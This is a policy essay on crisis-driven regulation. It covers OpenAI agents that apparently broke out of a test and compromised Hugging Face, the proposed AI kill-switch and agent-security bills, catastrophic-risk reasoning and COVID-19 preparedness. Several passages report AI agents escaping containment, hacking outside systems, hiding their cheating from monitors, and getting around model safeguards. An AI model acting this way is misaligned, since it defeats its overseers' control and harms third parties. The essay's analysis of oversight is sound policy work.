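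In early September two more House members proposed a bill on the security of AI agents, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", but Altman declined to attend.

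In Birkland's terms, the breach put the problem on the agenda, but it had not produced a federal law by the end of November. The clearest changes so far came from OpenAI itself, which delayed training, isolated its tests more strictly and spent more on monitoring. Outsiders cannot easily check how well these measures work.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It would cover a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

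Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, to cut off all its users or particular accounts, and to shut it down. It would also have to report any "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
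- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not respond within five days, the request would be considered denied. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

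A company that broke the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from the system, less than the $2 million penalty, while one that earned $30 billion a year would take in about $82 million a day. If an order stopped most of that income, paying the $20 million penalty would be cheaper than obeying, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

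### Would it have applied to the breach?

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses problems caused by two events. One is the breach. The other began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

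The bill would probably not have covered the breach. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and OpenAI was running a structured test of its models' hacking skills. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the models had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have a good argument that the exclusion applied.

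The models might also fall outside the bill. The one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never offered to customers or the public. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in 2026, so it had no revenue in the previous calendar year. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, every new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release. The department could close that gap when it updates the definitions.

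The June episode fits no better, because the Secretary could order a shutdown only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred. In June the government knew that people could bypass a safeguard, but none of the four kinds of covered incident had taken place.

A working switch would not have stopped the breach either. OpenAI already had one, but by the time the company discovered what was happening, halted the tests and deactivated the prototype, the agents had been active outside their test environment for more than a week. The 15-day deadline would have made no difference, since OpenAI went public two days after its first alert.

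The bill fits the breach poorly because its draft predates the news. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies had heard of the breach. Like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, Lieu and Moran had a proposal ready and attached it to the problem in the news.

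The bill is a poorly targeted response to the breach, but it could still be a good law. If companies can already shut down their systems, requiring them to keep that ability would burden them little, and the ability could matter a great deal if a system in public use ever resisted its operators. A greater danger is that Congress might pass the bill and think it had dealt with the breach.

### A powerful machine or a careless company?

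Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, thinks lawmakers accepted OpenAI's description of its own failure. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI presented its models as so capable and determined that they fought their way out of confinement. In her view, OpenAI's apology also served as an advertisement shortly before the company expected to sell shares to the public, though she does not think it staged the breach. She objects that a story about an over-powerful machine naturally leads lawmakers to a kill switch.

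Klonick sees OpenAI as an ordinary company that cut corners. It turned off safeguards, contained its models badly and harmed another company. Nobody outside the company oversaw its tests, no rule required it to tell anyone about them beforehand, and it was unclear who was liable for the damage. She wants Congress to require independent audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, incident reports, and compensation for outsiders who are harmed. She also warns that a poor rule will be hard to replace, citing the cookie notices that websites still display.

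OpenAI's August account supports much of this, especially its admission that an early warning went unheeded. But Klonick's claim that someone left the door open understates what the models did. A careless company could let any program out of a test, but most programs would not then break into another company. According to OpenAI, the test gave the models no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour. Its president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that about 700 of some 10,000 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face, and that agents spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

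Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* disagrees with those who played down the danger, arguing that the breach confirmed years of warnings. Models had schemed against their developers before, but in controlled experiments. Its author, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that the breach was a marketing stunt, because any benefit to OpenAI from looking powerful would hardly outweigh the harm of having a product it could not control. He also argues that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

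Platformer also notes that OpenAI promises in its safety policy to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it has adequate safeguards. Safety experts thought the prototype had reached that level, but OpenAI would not say at the time whether it had. The promise may be legally binding, because a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026.

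Many people on this side of the argument, including OpenAI, have called the breach a warning shot, which in AI debates means a limited incident that shows a larger danger while there is still time to act. Companies have little experience with agents this capable, so one serious failure can reasonably change expectations a great deal, as an early accident does in a young nuclear industry. But the breach doesn't show that any particular remedy is right. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, used it to renew its call for an international ban, but justifying a ban would take evidence about far more than one failed test.

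The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also regards the breach as a clear warning shot, yet its advice overlaps with Klonick's. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want the government to learn about powerful models when a company starts using them internally, rather than only before release. They also recommend a common standard for reporting these models' risks and fixed procedures for reporting incidents. They note that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, so the public knows only what the companies chose to disclose.

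IAPS also recommends measures that Klonick does not discuss. One is identifiers that would let the operators of vital systems recognise and trace AI agents. Another would require companies to make a documented case that a system is safe before using it where failure could be disastrous. But IAPS and Klonick agree that the main gap was the lack of any outside check on how OpenAI ran its tests, whether the greater danger is the machine or the company.

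### The other bills

The agent security bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. Those organisations would keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents, check what each one does, and record its actions in logs that nobody can alter.

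Such logs might have helped OpenAI, since its agents tried to hide what they had done. An inventory would have helped Hugging Face less, because a list of its own software would not have included the intruder. The standards would also be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press companies seeking federal contracts to meet them.

On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Their proposal appears to be the FRONTIER Act, which is closer than the Lieu-Moran bill to what Klonick and IAPS want. The act is part of a dispute over whether federal rules should replace state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports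 that the original text would stop states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. On 19 November one sponsor outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not published the new text.

| Bill | Main provision | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies keep the ability to shut down AI systems they offer to others | In a House committee, late November |
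| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits of the most powerful models | Introduced in the House; revision outlined in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for tracking and checking AI agents | Introduced in the House, September |
| Senator Mark Warner's agent bill | Independent bodies vet companies that sell agents | Introduced in the Senate by early September |

Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January. But ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have repeatedly failed. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which may help him more in the next Congress than in this one.

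None of the bills in the table is mainly about who pays for the damage, the question Hawley pressed at the hearing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified that victims might already be able to sue under negligence or product liability law, but that he expected years of confusing court decisions. He urged Congress to consider making companies pay regardless of fault when an agent injures or kills someone or damages critical infrastructure. As far as anyone knows, the breach did none of these things, so that rule would probably not have covered it.

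The courts may act before lawmakers do. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". The case will partly test Dickinson's argument that existing law is adequate for AI. But courts can rule only if someone brings a suitable case. Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but it has been working with OpenAI, and its chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI's staff.

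### Why earlier incidents drew little response

A series of attacks in Mexico deserved more attention, given the harm they did. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes how an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into nine government agencies, including the tax and election authorities. AI did about three quarters of the work. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. Claude also identified a way into a large water utility's equipment without being asked to look for one. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the Senate that an attempted break-in failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

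Washington hardly reacted. It had also done little after November 2025, when Anthropic revealed that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. In April 2026 Anthropic reported, deep in a 244-page document, that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, had escaped a test environment and posted material on public websites.

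Digital Spirits suggests that the July breach stood out because it made a good story and because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. Lesser-known security firms had reported the Mexican attacks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic publicised the Chinese operation and it made the front pages, yet politicians soon forgot it.

Another difference is that no person chose Hugging Face as the target of the July breach. Humans directed the Chinese operation, and Covino and colleagues point out that a simulated user had told Mythos to escape. With no spy or criminal to blame, politicians turned their attention to the developer, an American company they could summon and investigate. They also had bills ready, and the export-control order had already made shutdown powers a subject of debate. There have been too few incidents to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

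More cases appeared as companies began to look for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed another in early August. The NTSB had similarly searched old records of near misses only after the collision near Reagan National Airport. Senator Andy Kim said at the hearing that many incidents with AI agents may never become public, so how often they happen is unknown. A rise in reports could mean the agents are becoming more dangerous or that companies are looking harder.

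### The safeguards that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's investigators had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The safeguards worked as designed, but their designers had not planned for this situation, just as cockpit doors meant to keep out hijackers also kept out a pilot.

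The damage seems to have been small, since the investigators quickly found a substitute, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack data on their own computers. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures. Others drew a broader lesson, and within days Nvidia, which sells AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for defenders. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort by companies that want to avoid limits on open models.

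Platformer also says that the Trump administration had forced American companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. If so, the government's earlier alarm about AI hacking had hindered the victims of an AI hack. Platformer's claim has some support, since the June order came after researchers bypassed this kind of safeguard, and the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that wanted to avoid a similar order had good reason to make their safeguards strict.

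But the order can't have created these limits, because it was a reaction to someone getting around them. Anthropic had already chosen in April to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations, as Epoch AI recounted in June. The order had also expired two weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. Hugging Face has not named the models that refused, so outsiders can't compare their safeguards before and after June. The government's reaction may have tightened the limits, but the companies would have had some of them anyway.

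Removing the safeguards would help attackers as well as defenders. Covino and colleagues recommend giving trusted defenders access to capable models with fewer restrictions, starting with government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure. OpenAI already had such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the breach. A company needs to arrange this access before an attack for it to be useful in an emergency.

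## Catastrophes too large to learn from afterwards

All the rules described so far came from people who had survived a disaster and could study what went wrong. An existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, would leave nobody able to do this. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for such dangers because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People's instincts and institutions come from long experience with epidemics, wars and accidents, none of which threatened the species. To prevent an existential catastrophe, people would have to predict it and pay to stop it before one had ever happened.

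People can sometimes learn about a catastrophe from milder versions of it. Small meteorites, for example, hit the Earth often enough to help scientists estimate how often a huge one will. But Bostrom thought most of the serious existential risks had no such precedent. He also expected countries to spend too little on reducing them, because safety from extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it. A country with 4 percent of the world's people that acts alone pays the whole cost and gets about 4 percent of the benefit.

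### Why people neglect the rarest dangers

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener describes the politics of this problem in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin something they share, as when fishermen empty a sea. Fishermen can watch the catch shrink and learn to agree on limits. But Wiener writes about catastrophes so rare that people have no such experience to learn from, and he gives three reasons why people neglect them.

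The first reason is the availability heuristic in reverse. If no example of a danger comes to mind, people tend to treat it as if it didn't exist. The second, which Wiener calls mass numbing, is that sympathy doesn't grow with the number of victims, and one named child can move people more than a million strangers. The third is that punishment can't deter anyone if no court will be left to impose it. Deterrence weakens well before that point, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million.

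The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener argues that experts worry more about these rare catastrophes. He also thinks the best reason for acting early is that governments can't learn from experience with them, rather than that the risks are uncertain. Many small risks are uncertain too, but governments can sensibly handle those by trying a rule and correcting it later.

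Governments don't always neglect such risks, though. In July 1994 astronomers watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. That summer a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives asked NASA for a plan to find objects that might hit the Earth, and by 2011 NASA had found more than 90 percent of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The comet gave people a vivid example without hurting anyone. But this was an easy case, because the search was cheap and no industry opposed it.

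### The anthropic shadow

Survivors may also underestimate a danger because they can only study the history of a world that survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, examine this possibility with a simple model. Suppose that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, has probability P of happening in some long period, and that humanity survives it with probability Q. The chance that people living afterwards will find the catastrophe in their past is:

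PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Their example sets P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. If the people on these planets took 9 percent as the true risk, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a historical estimate of the risk of an event that would certainly kill everyone.

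The effect is small for disasters that most people survive. If Q is 0.9, survivors find the catastrophe in their past 47 percent of the time, close to the true rate of 50 percent. The argument therefore hardly applies to reactor accidents or ordinary pandemics. Ćirković and colleagues wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas replies that survival is itself evidence of a low risk, and that this cancels the bias. Suppose, for example, that humanity has lived through 11 periods and one eruption, and that any eruption had a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. Someone thinks the risk of an eruption per period is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

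Among survivors, a record of one eruption in 11 periods favours the higher risk by about 4 to 1, because survivors on a very dangerous planet would usually have had a quiet past, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39 percent at the lower risk and only 0.14 percent at the higher one, which favours the lower risk by about 280 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 72 to 1. These odds would be exactly the same if eruptions had never killed anyone, so the survivors can trust the frequency they observe.

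The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence of a low risk. A defender of the anthropic shadow can say that only survivors can ask the question, so they learn nothing from the answer, just as a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes learns nothing about smaller fish from his catch. Thomas answers that it depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. He also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and could have seen humanity die out. The Martian should clearly count humanity's survival as evidence of a low risk, and Thomas sees no reason why a human who knows the same facts should disagree.

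*Against Anthropic Shadow* objects instead that the argument works only if people think of themselves as random members of one particular group of observers, and that choosing a different group changes the answer. Bostrom himself rejects the Doomsday Argument, which also concludes that humanity underestimates its risk of extinction, because it has this weakness.

Thomas's reply seems correct for dangers with a long record. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If natural events had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of surviving this long would be about one in a million, so the natural risk is almost certainly lower. But dangers created by people have no such record. If nuclear weapons had brought a 1 in 100 chance of destroying civilisation each year, civilisation would still have had a 45 percent chance of surviving 80 years. A few decades without a catastrophe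 are therefore weak evidence of safety, even if there is no anthropic shadow.

### COVID-19 and the unfinished agreement

Even an enormous disaster can leave nearly everyone alive to learn from it. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and the International Monetary Fund forecast that it would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. If a disaster's size were enough to make governments prepare, COVID-19 should have made them do so.

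Governments spent heavily on the emergency and far less on preventing the next one. The U.S. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for response and relief. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion, about 1.4 percent as much, on vaccines, tests and surveillance for future pandemics, and Congress funded little of it. Birkland found nearly the same ratio between prevention and relief in American spending on natural disasters. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. But in August 2025 the health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, a type that was among the first available in 2020.

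By September 2021, Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws permanently weakening officials' authority over public health. Some legislators thought that closing schools and churches had done more harm than good, and they wanted to correct what they saw as an overreaction. People drew opposite lessons from the pandemic, and each side could point to real harm.

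The World Bank and WHO estimated in 2022 that the world needed another $10.5 billion a year of international funding to prepare for pandemics. A new Pandemic Fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, through 2024. If a pandemic that costs $13.8 trillion happens once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year. Spending the $10.5 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced that loss by 8 percent, even without counting lives saved, so by that test the world has under-reacted.

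Countries made some progress in 2024, when they tightened the existing international health rules. Ethiopia's health minister told a WHO meeting that large investments in laboratories, oxygen and staff prompted by the pandemic had helped with later outbreaks, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026). But the main new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, isn't in force, although countries adopted the text in May 2025 after three years of negotiation. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the United States took no part in the final talks. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

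Countries can't sign the WHO pandemic agreement until they settle an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies make from them. After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20 percent of what they produce in a pandemic, at least half of it free. Many poorer countries want binding contracts, because rich countries bought most of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

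*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the African countries' position that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits must have equal weight. They propose that each country or region keep its own samples and data, and that manufacturers sign contracts before using them. Some negotiators think companies can get genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that countries will share quickly only if they can trace what happens to their data and see what they get in return.

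Some of the trouble comes from the agreement itself. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* points out that the agreement does not firmly require sharing patents and know-how, so the same argument has returned in the talks on the annex. The United States is also making separate deals with some African countries, and these deals could let data bypass the new system.

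In May 2026 the negotiators got another year. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs them, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that countries now aim to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly. On that schedule, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after the outbreak began.

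In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador who co-chaired the original pandemic agreement talks, warns that long negotiations lose the diplomats and health experts who were there at the start. But she also argues that a weak agreement is better than none because countries can build on it later. Countries have revised the International Health Regulations several times, which gives this argument some support.

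### Would a warning shot from AI be enough?

Many people who work on AI governance hope that a limited AI disaster will persuade governments to act before an unlimited one occurs. They reason that extinction by AI can sound like science fiction, but a week without electricity in several countries would not. COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent, and so far the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 has produced bills but no federal law.

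Suppose that serious AI accidents keep happening, and that each has a 1 in 20 chance of being one from which humanity can't recover. If nobody learns anything, the chance that at least one of the first ten is unrecoverable is about 40 percent. If people learn enough from each accident to halve the danger of the next, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Half of that remaining risk comes from the first accident, and learning from accidents can't reduce it because there are no earlier ones to learn from.

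Some researchers expect people to ignore the warnings. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, argued that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI. He cited a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Of the people who were alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with only 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, and that no event would make it similarly acceptable to worry about AI. That now looks too pessimistic, because in 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that AI could cause extinction. The worry became respectable without a disaster, though it hasn't yet led to strict laws.

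Others fear that people will draw the wrong lesson. In a 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a series of accidents with early AI systems, such as crashes of driverless vehicles. Engineers correct each fault, the systems get more capable and reliable, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. But a system with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so they could not tell from a good record whether it was trustworthy. If it was not, the first clear warning would come when they could no longer stop it.

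A frightened government could also do harm by seizing control of the leading companies and racing to build a military version, or by banning a useful technology that had nothing to do with the accident. The retreat from nuclear power shows how damaging a badly aimed reaction can be. A stranger argument is that ordinary safety work is dangerous, because preventing small failures lets AI systems become more powerful before the first big one. But that assumes a big failure is inevitable and that people would respond well to the small ones. Neither is certain, and the small failures would hurt people.

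The history of international agreements is a rough check on these predictions.

| Event | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline and partial ban on nuclear tests within a year | Test-ban talks had begun in 1958 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No treaty | The harm stayed in one country |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol in 1987 | A framework treaty existed, and substitute chemicals were on the way |
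| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties in five months | A trusted agency had guidelines ready |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | Little fallout reached other countries |
| COVID-19, 2019 onwards | Agreement adopted in 2025, not yet open for signature | Rich and poor countries disagree about who owes what |

In the quick successes, experts had prepared a remedy, the harm or danger crossed borders, and rival governments each had something to gain. When the Chernobyl accident happened, both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could draft treaties and had published guidelines on the same subjects. Proof of the cause was not always needed, since countries signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that industrial chemicals had caused the ozone hole.

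Even the fastest agreements were narrow. The 1986 treaties require a country to warn others of a nuclear accident and provide for help afterwards. They don't cover reactor safety, which had no treaty until 1994. If AI follows the same pattern, a bad accident might quickly produce an agreement to report such events. Limits on building powerful systems would take much longer, especially because the United States and China are competing to build them and no agency has comparable standing with both.

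Six famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and people remember them partly because they were dramatic. A warning shot may help, but it doesn't guarantee regulation, and countries have sometimes acted without one. They agreed in 1959 to keep weapons out of Antarctica, and in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without waiting for a disaster in either place.

### When the extreme case is imaginary

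An imagined disaster can distort policy just as a real one can. Bostrom describes someone who asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person in the process. The story makes a serious point about giving powerful machines badly chosen goals, but it is also more memorable than a statistic, and a reader may start to judge every AI system by it. The reader also can't check how typical the story is, as they could with a real case, because an imagined disaster has no base rate.

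The same paper shows how uncertain such forecasts are. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct by likelihood, and put the deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanobots first, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. Nobody has built such nanobots, while AI has advanced rapidly. He offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, and a danger that hasn't arrived in 24 years may still arrive. But people who forecast extinction can't improve the way weather forecasters do, by finding out every day whether they were right.

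The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best sceptical argument on this problem in 2024. They say a government that restricts people's freedom should have reasons those people can check. A reliable probability can come from a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and neither exists for human extinction caused by AI. Estimates of that risk are therefore personal judgments, and expressing them as numbers makes them look more precise than they are. The proposed restrictions, however, would definitely cause harm, such as slowing medical research and giving more power to the few companies allowed to continue.

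Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for this happening by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuading the other side, but hardly narrowed the gap.

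When the stakes are very large, small errors in estimating probability matter more. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. If planners also count a trillion people who might live later, it saves about a million. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so almost any policy can look worthwhile, even two that contradict each other.

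This is a strong argument against basing any decision on a tiny, invented probability. It is weaker against people who think the risk is several percent, because they don't need trillions of future lives to justify spending money on it. The lack of a reliable estimate isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero. Both groups in the tournament also underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. This weakens any reassurance based on slow progress, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

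Some imagined catastrophes take little effort to investigate. Before the first atomic test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not and went ahead. They were clearly right to check, even though the fear was mistaken.

### Planning for the worst

Sunstein, who named probability neglect, has also tried to work out when people should take worst cases seriously. He rejects the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might do serious harm. Doing nothing might do serious harm too, so the principle would forbid every option, including the precaution itself.

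In a 2007 book he proposed a narrower version for catastrophes. Under it, regulators should give full weight to the harm a disaster could cause, including any social collapse that might follow, even when the disaster is unlikely. They may also pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as a family does when it pays $300 to insure a $200,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it, an expected loss of $200. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, they may sometimes choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. They must always consider what the precaution costs.

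People who always followed maximin would make absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying, and the plane might crash, so a person following maximin would stay in New York. That would be a bad choice, because the person knows that crashes are very rare and would gain a lot from the better job.

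The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, suggested in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they give up by playing safe, and face an outcome they could not accept. He added that the outcome must be a realistic possibility. A check on a dangerous experiment could meet these conditions if the check required little sacrifice. Stopping all AI research is a harder case, because people with fatal diseases care a great deal about the cures that AI might help to find.

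Maximin offers little help when both action and inaction could be catastrophic. Wiener warns about this trade-off, and asteroids are an example. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a machine able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Because large impacts are so rare, they thought building the machine too early might increase the danger. Searching for asteroids before building the machine carried no such risk, and would give years of warning if anyone ever needed it.

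People can often give a range for a probability even if they can't give a single number. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of AI causing a catastrophe is between 1 and 10 percent. A long pause by one group of countries would halve that risk, but would add a risk of 0.5 to 3 percentage points that a more reckless rival takes the lead and causes its own catastrophe. Outside audits would cut the original risk by a fifth and add at most 0.1 percentage points.

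| Measure | Risk removed | Risk added | Net change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 0.5 to 5 points | 0.5 to 3 points | From 2.5 points worse to 4.5 points better |
| Outside audits | 0.2 to 2 points | 0 to 0.1 points | From 0.1 to 2 points better |

The audits help across the whole range, while the pause could do far more good than the audits or make matters worse. Someone who is confident that the risk is near 10 percent should still prefer the pause, unless its side effects are also near the top of their range. Someone who is unsure could begin with audits and use the findings to decide whether to pause. That order makes sense only if the evidence arrives before the danger, and people who expect very rapid AI progress doubt that it will.

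## Ways to stop one case from dictating the rule

People are more likely to get useful evidence in time if they decide before a disaster how they will learn from it. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, distinguishes learning to prepare for a crisis from preparing to learn from one. A shipping ministry prepares for a sinking by requiring lifeboats, and prepares to learn from one by having investigators, records and draft rules ready in advance.

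*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares how American, European and Japanese governments changed their rules after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses in its ten case studies range from cosmetic changes to new institutions. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), an earlier outline of the project, lists conditions that favour significant change, such as severe harm, a sense that it could happen here, and a series of similar crises. Governments can't arrange any of those, but they can influence another condition on the list, which is whether officials have already worked on reforms that opponents had blocked.

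*Policy Shock* mostly covers crises that led to new rules, so it can't show how often crises do so. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, suggests that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have changed regulation much, and that the American acid rain programme of 1990 didn't need a crisis.

### Proposals prepared before the crisis

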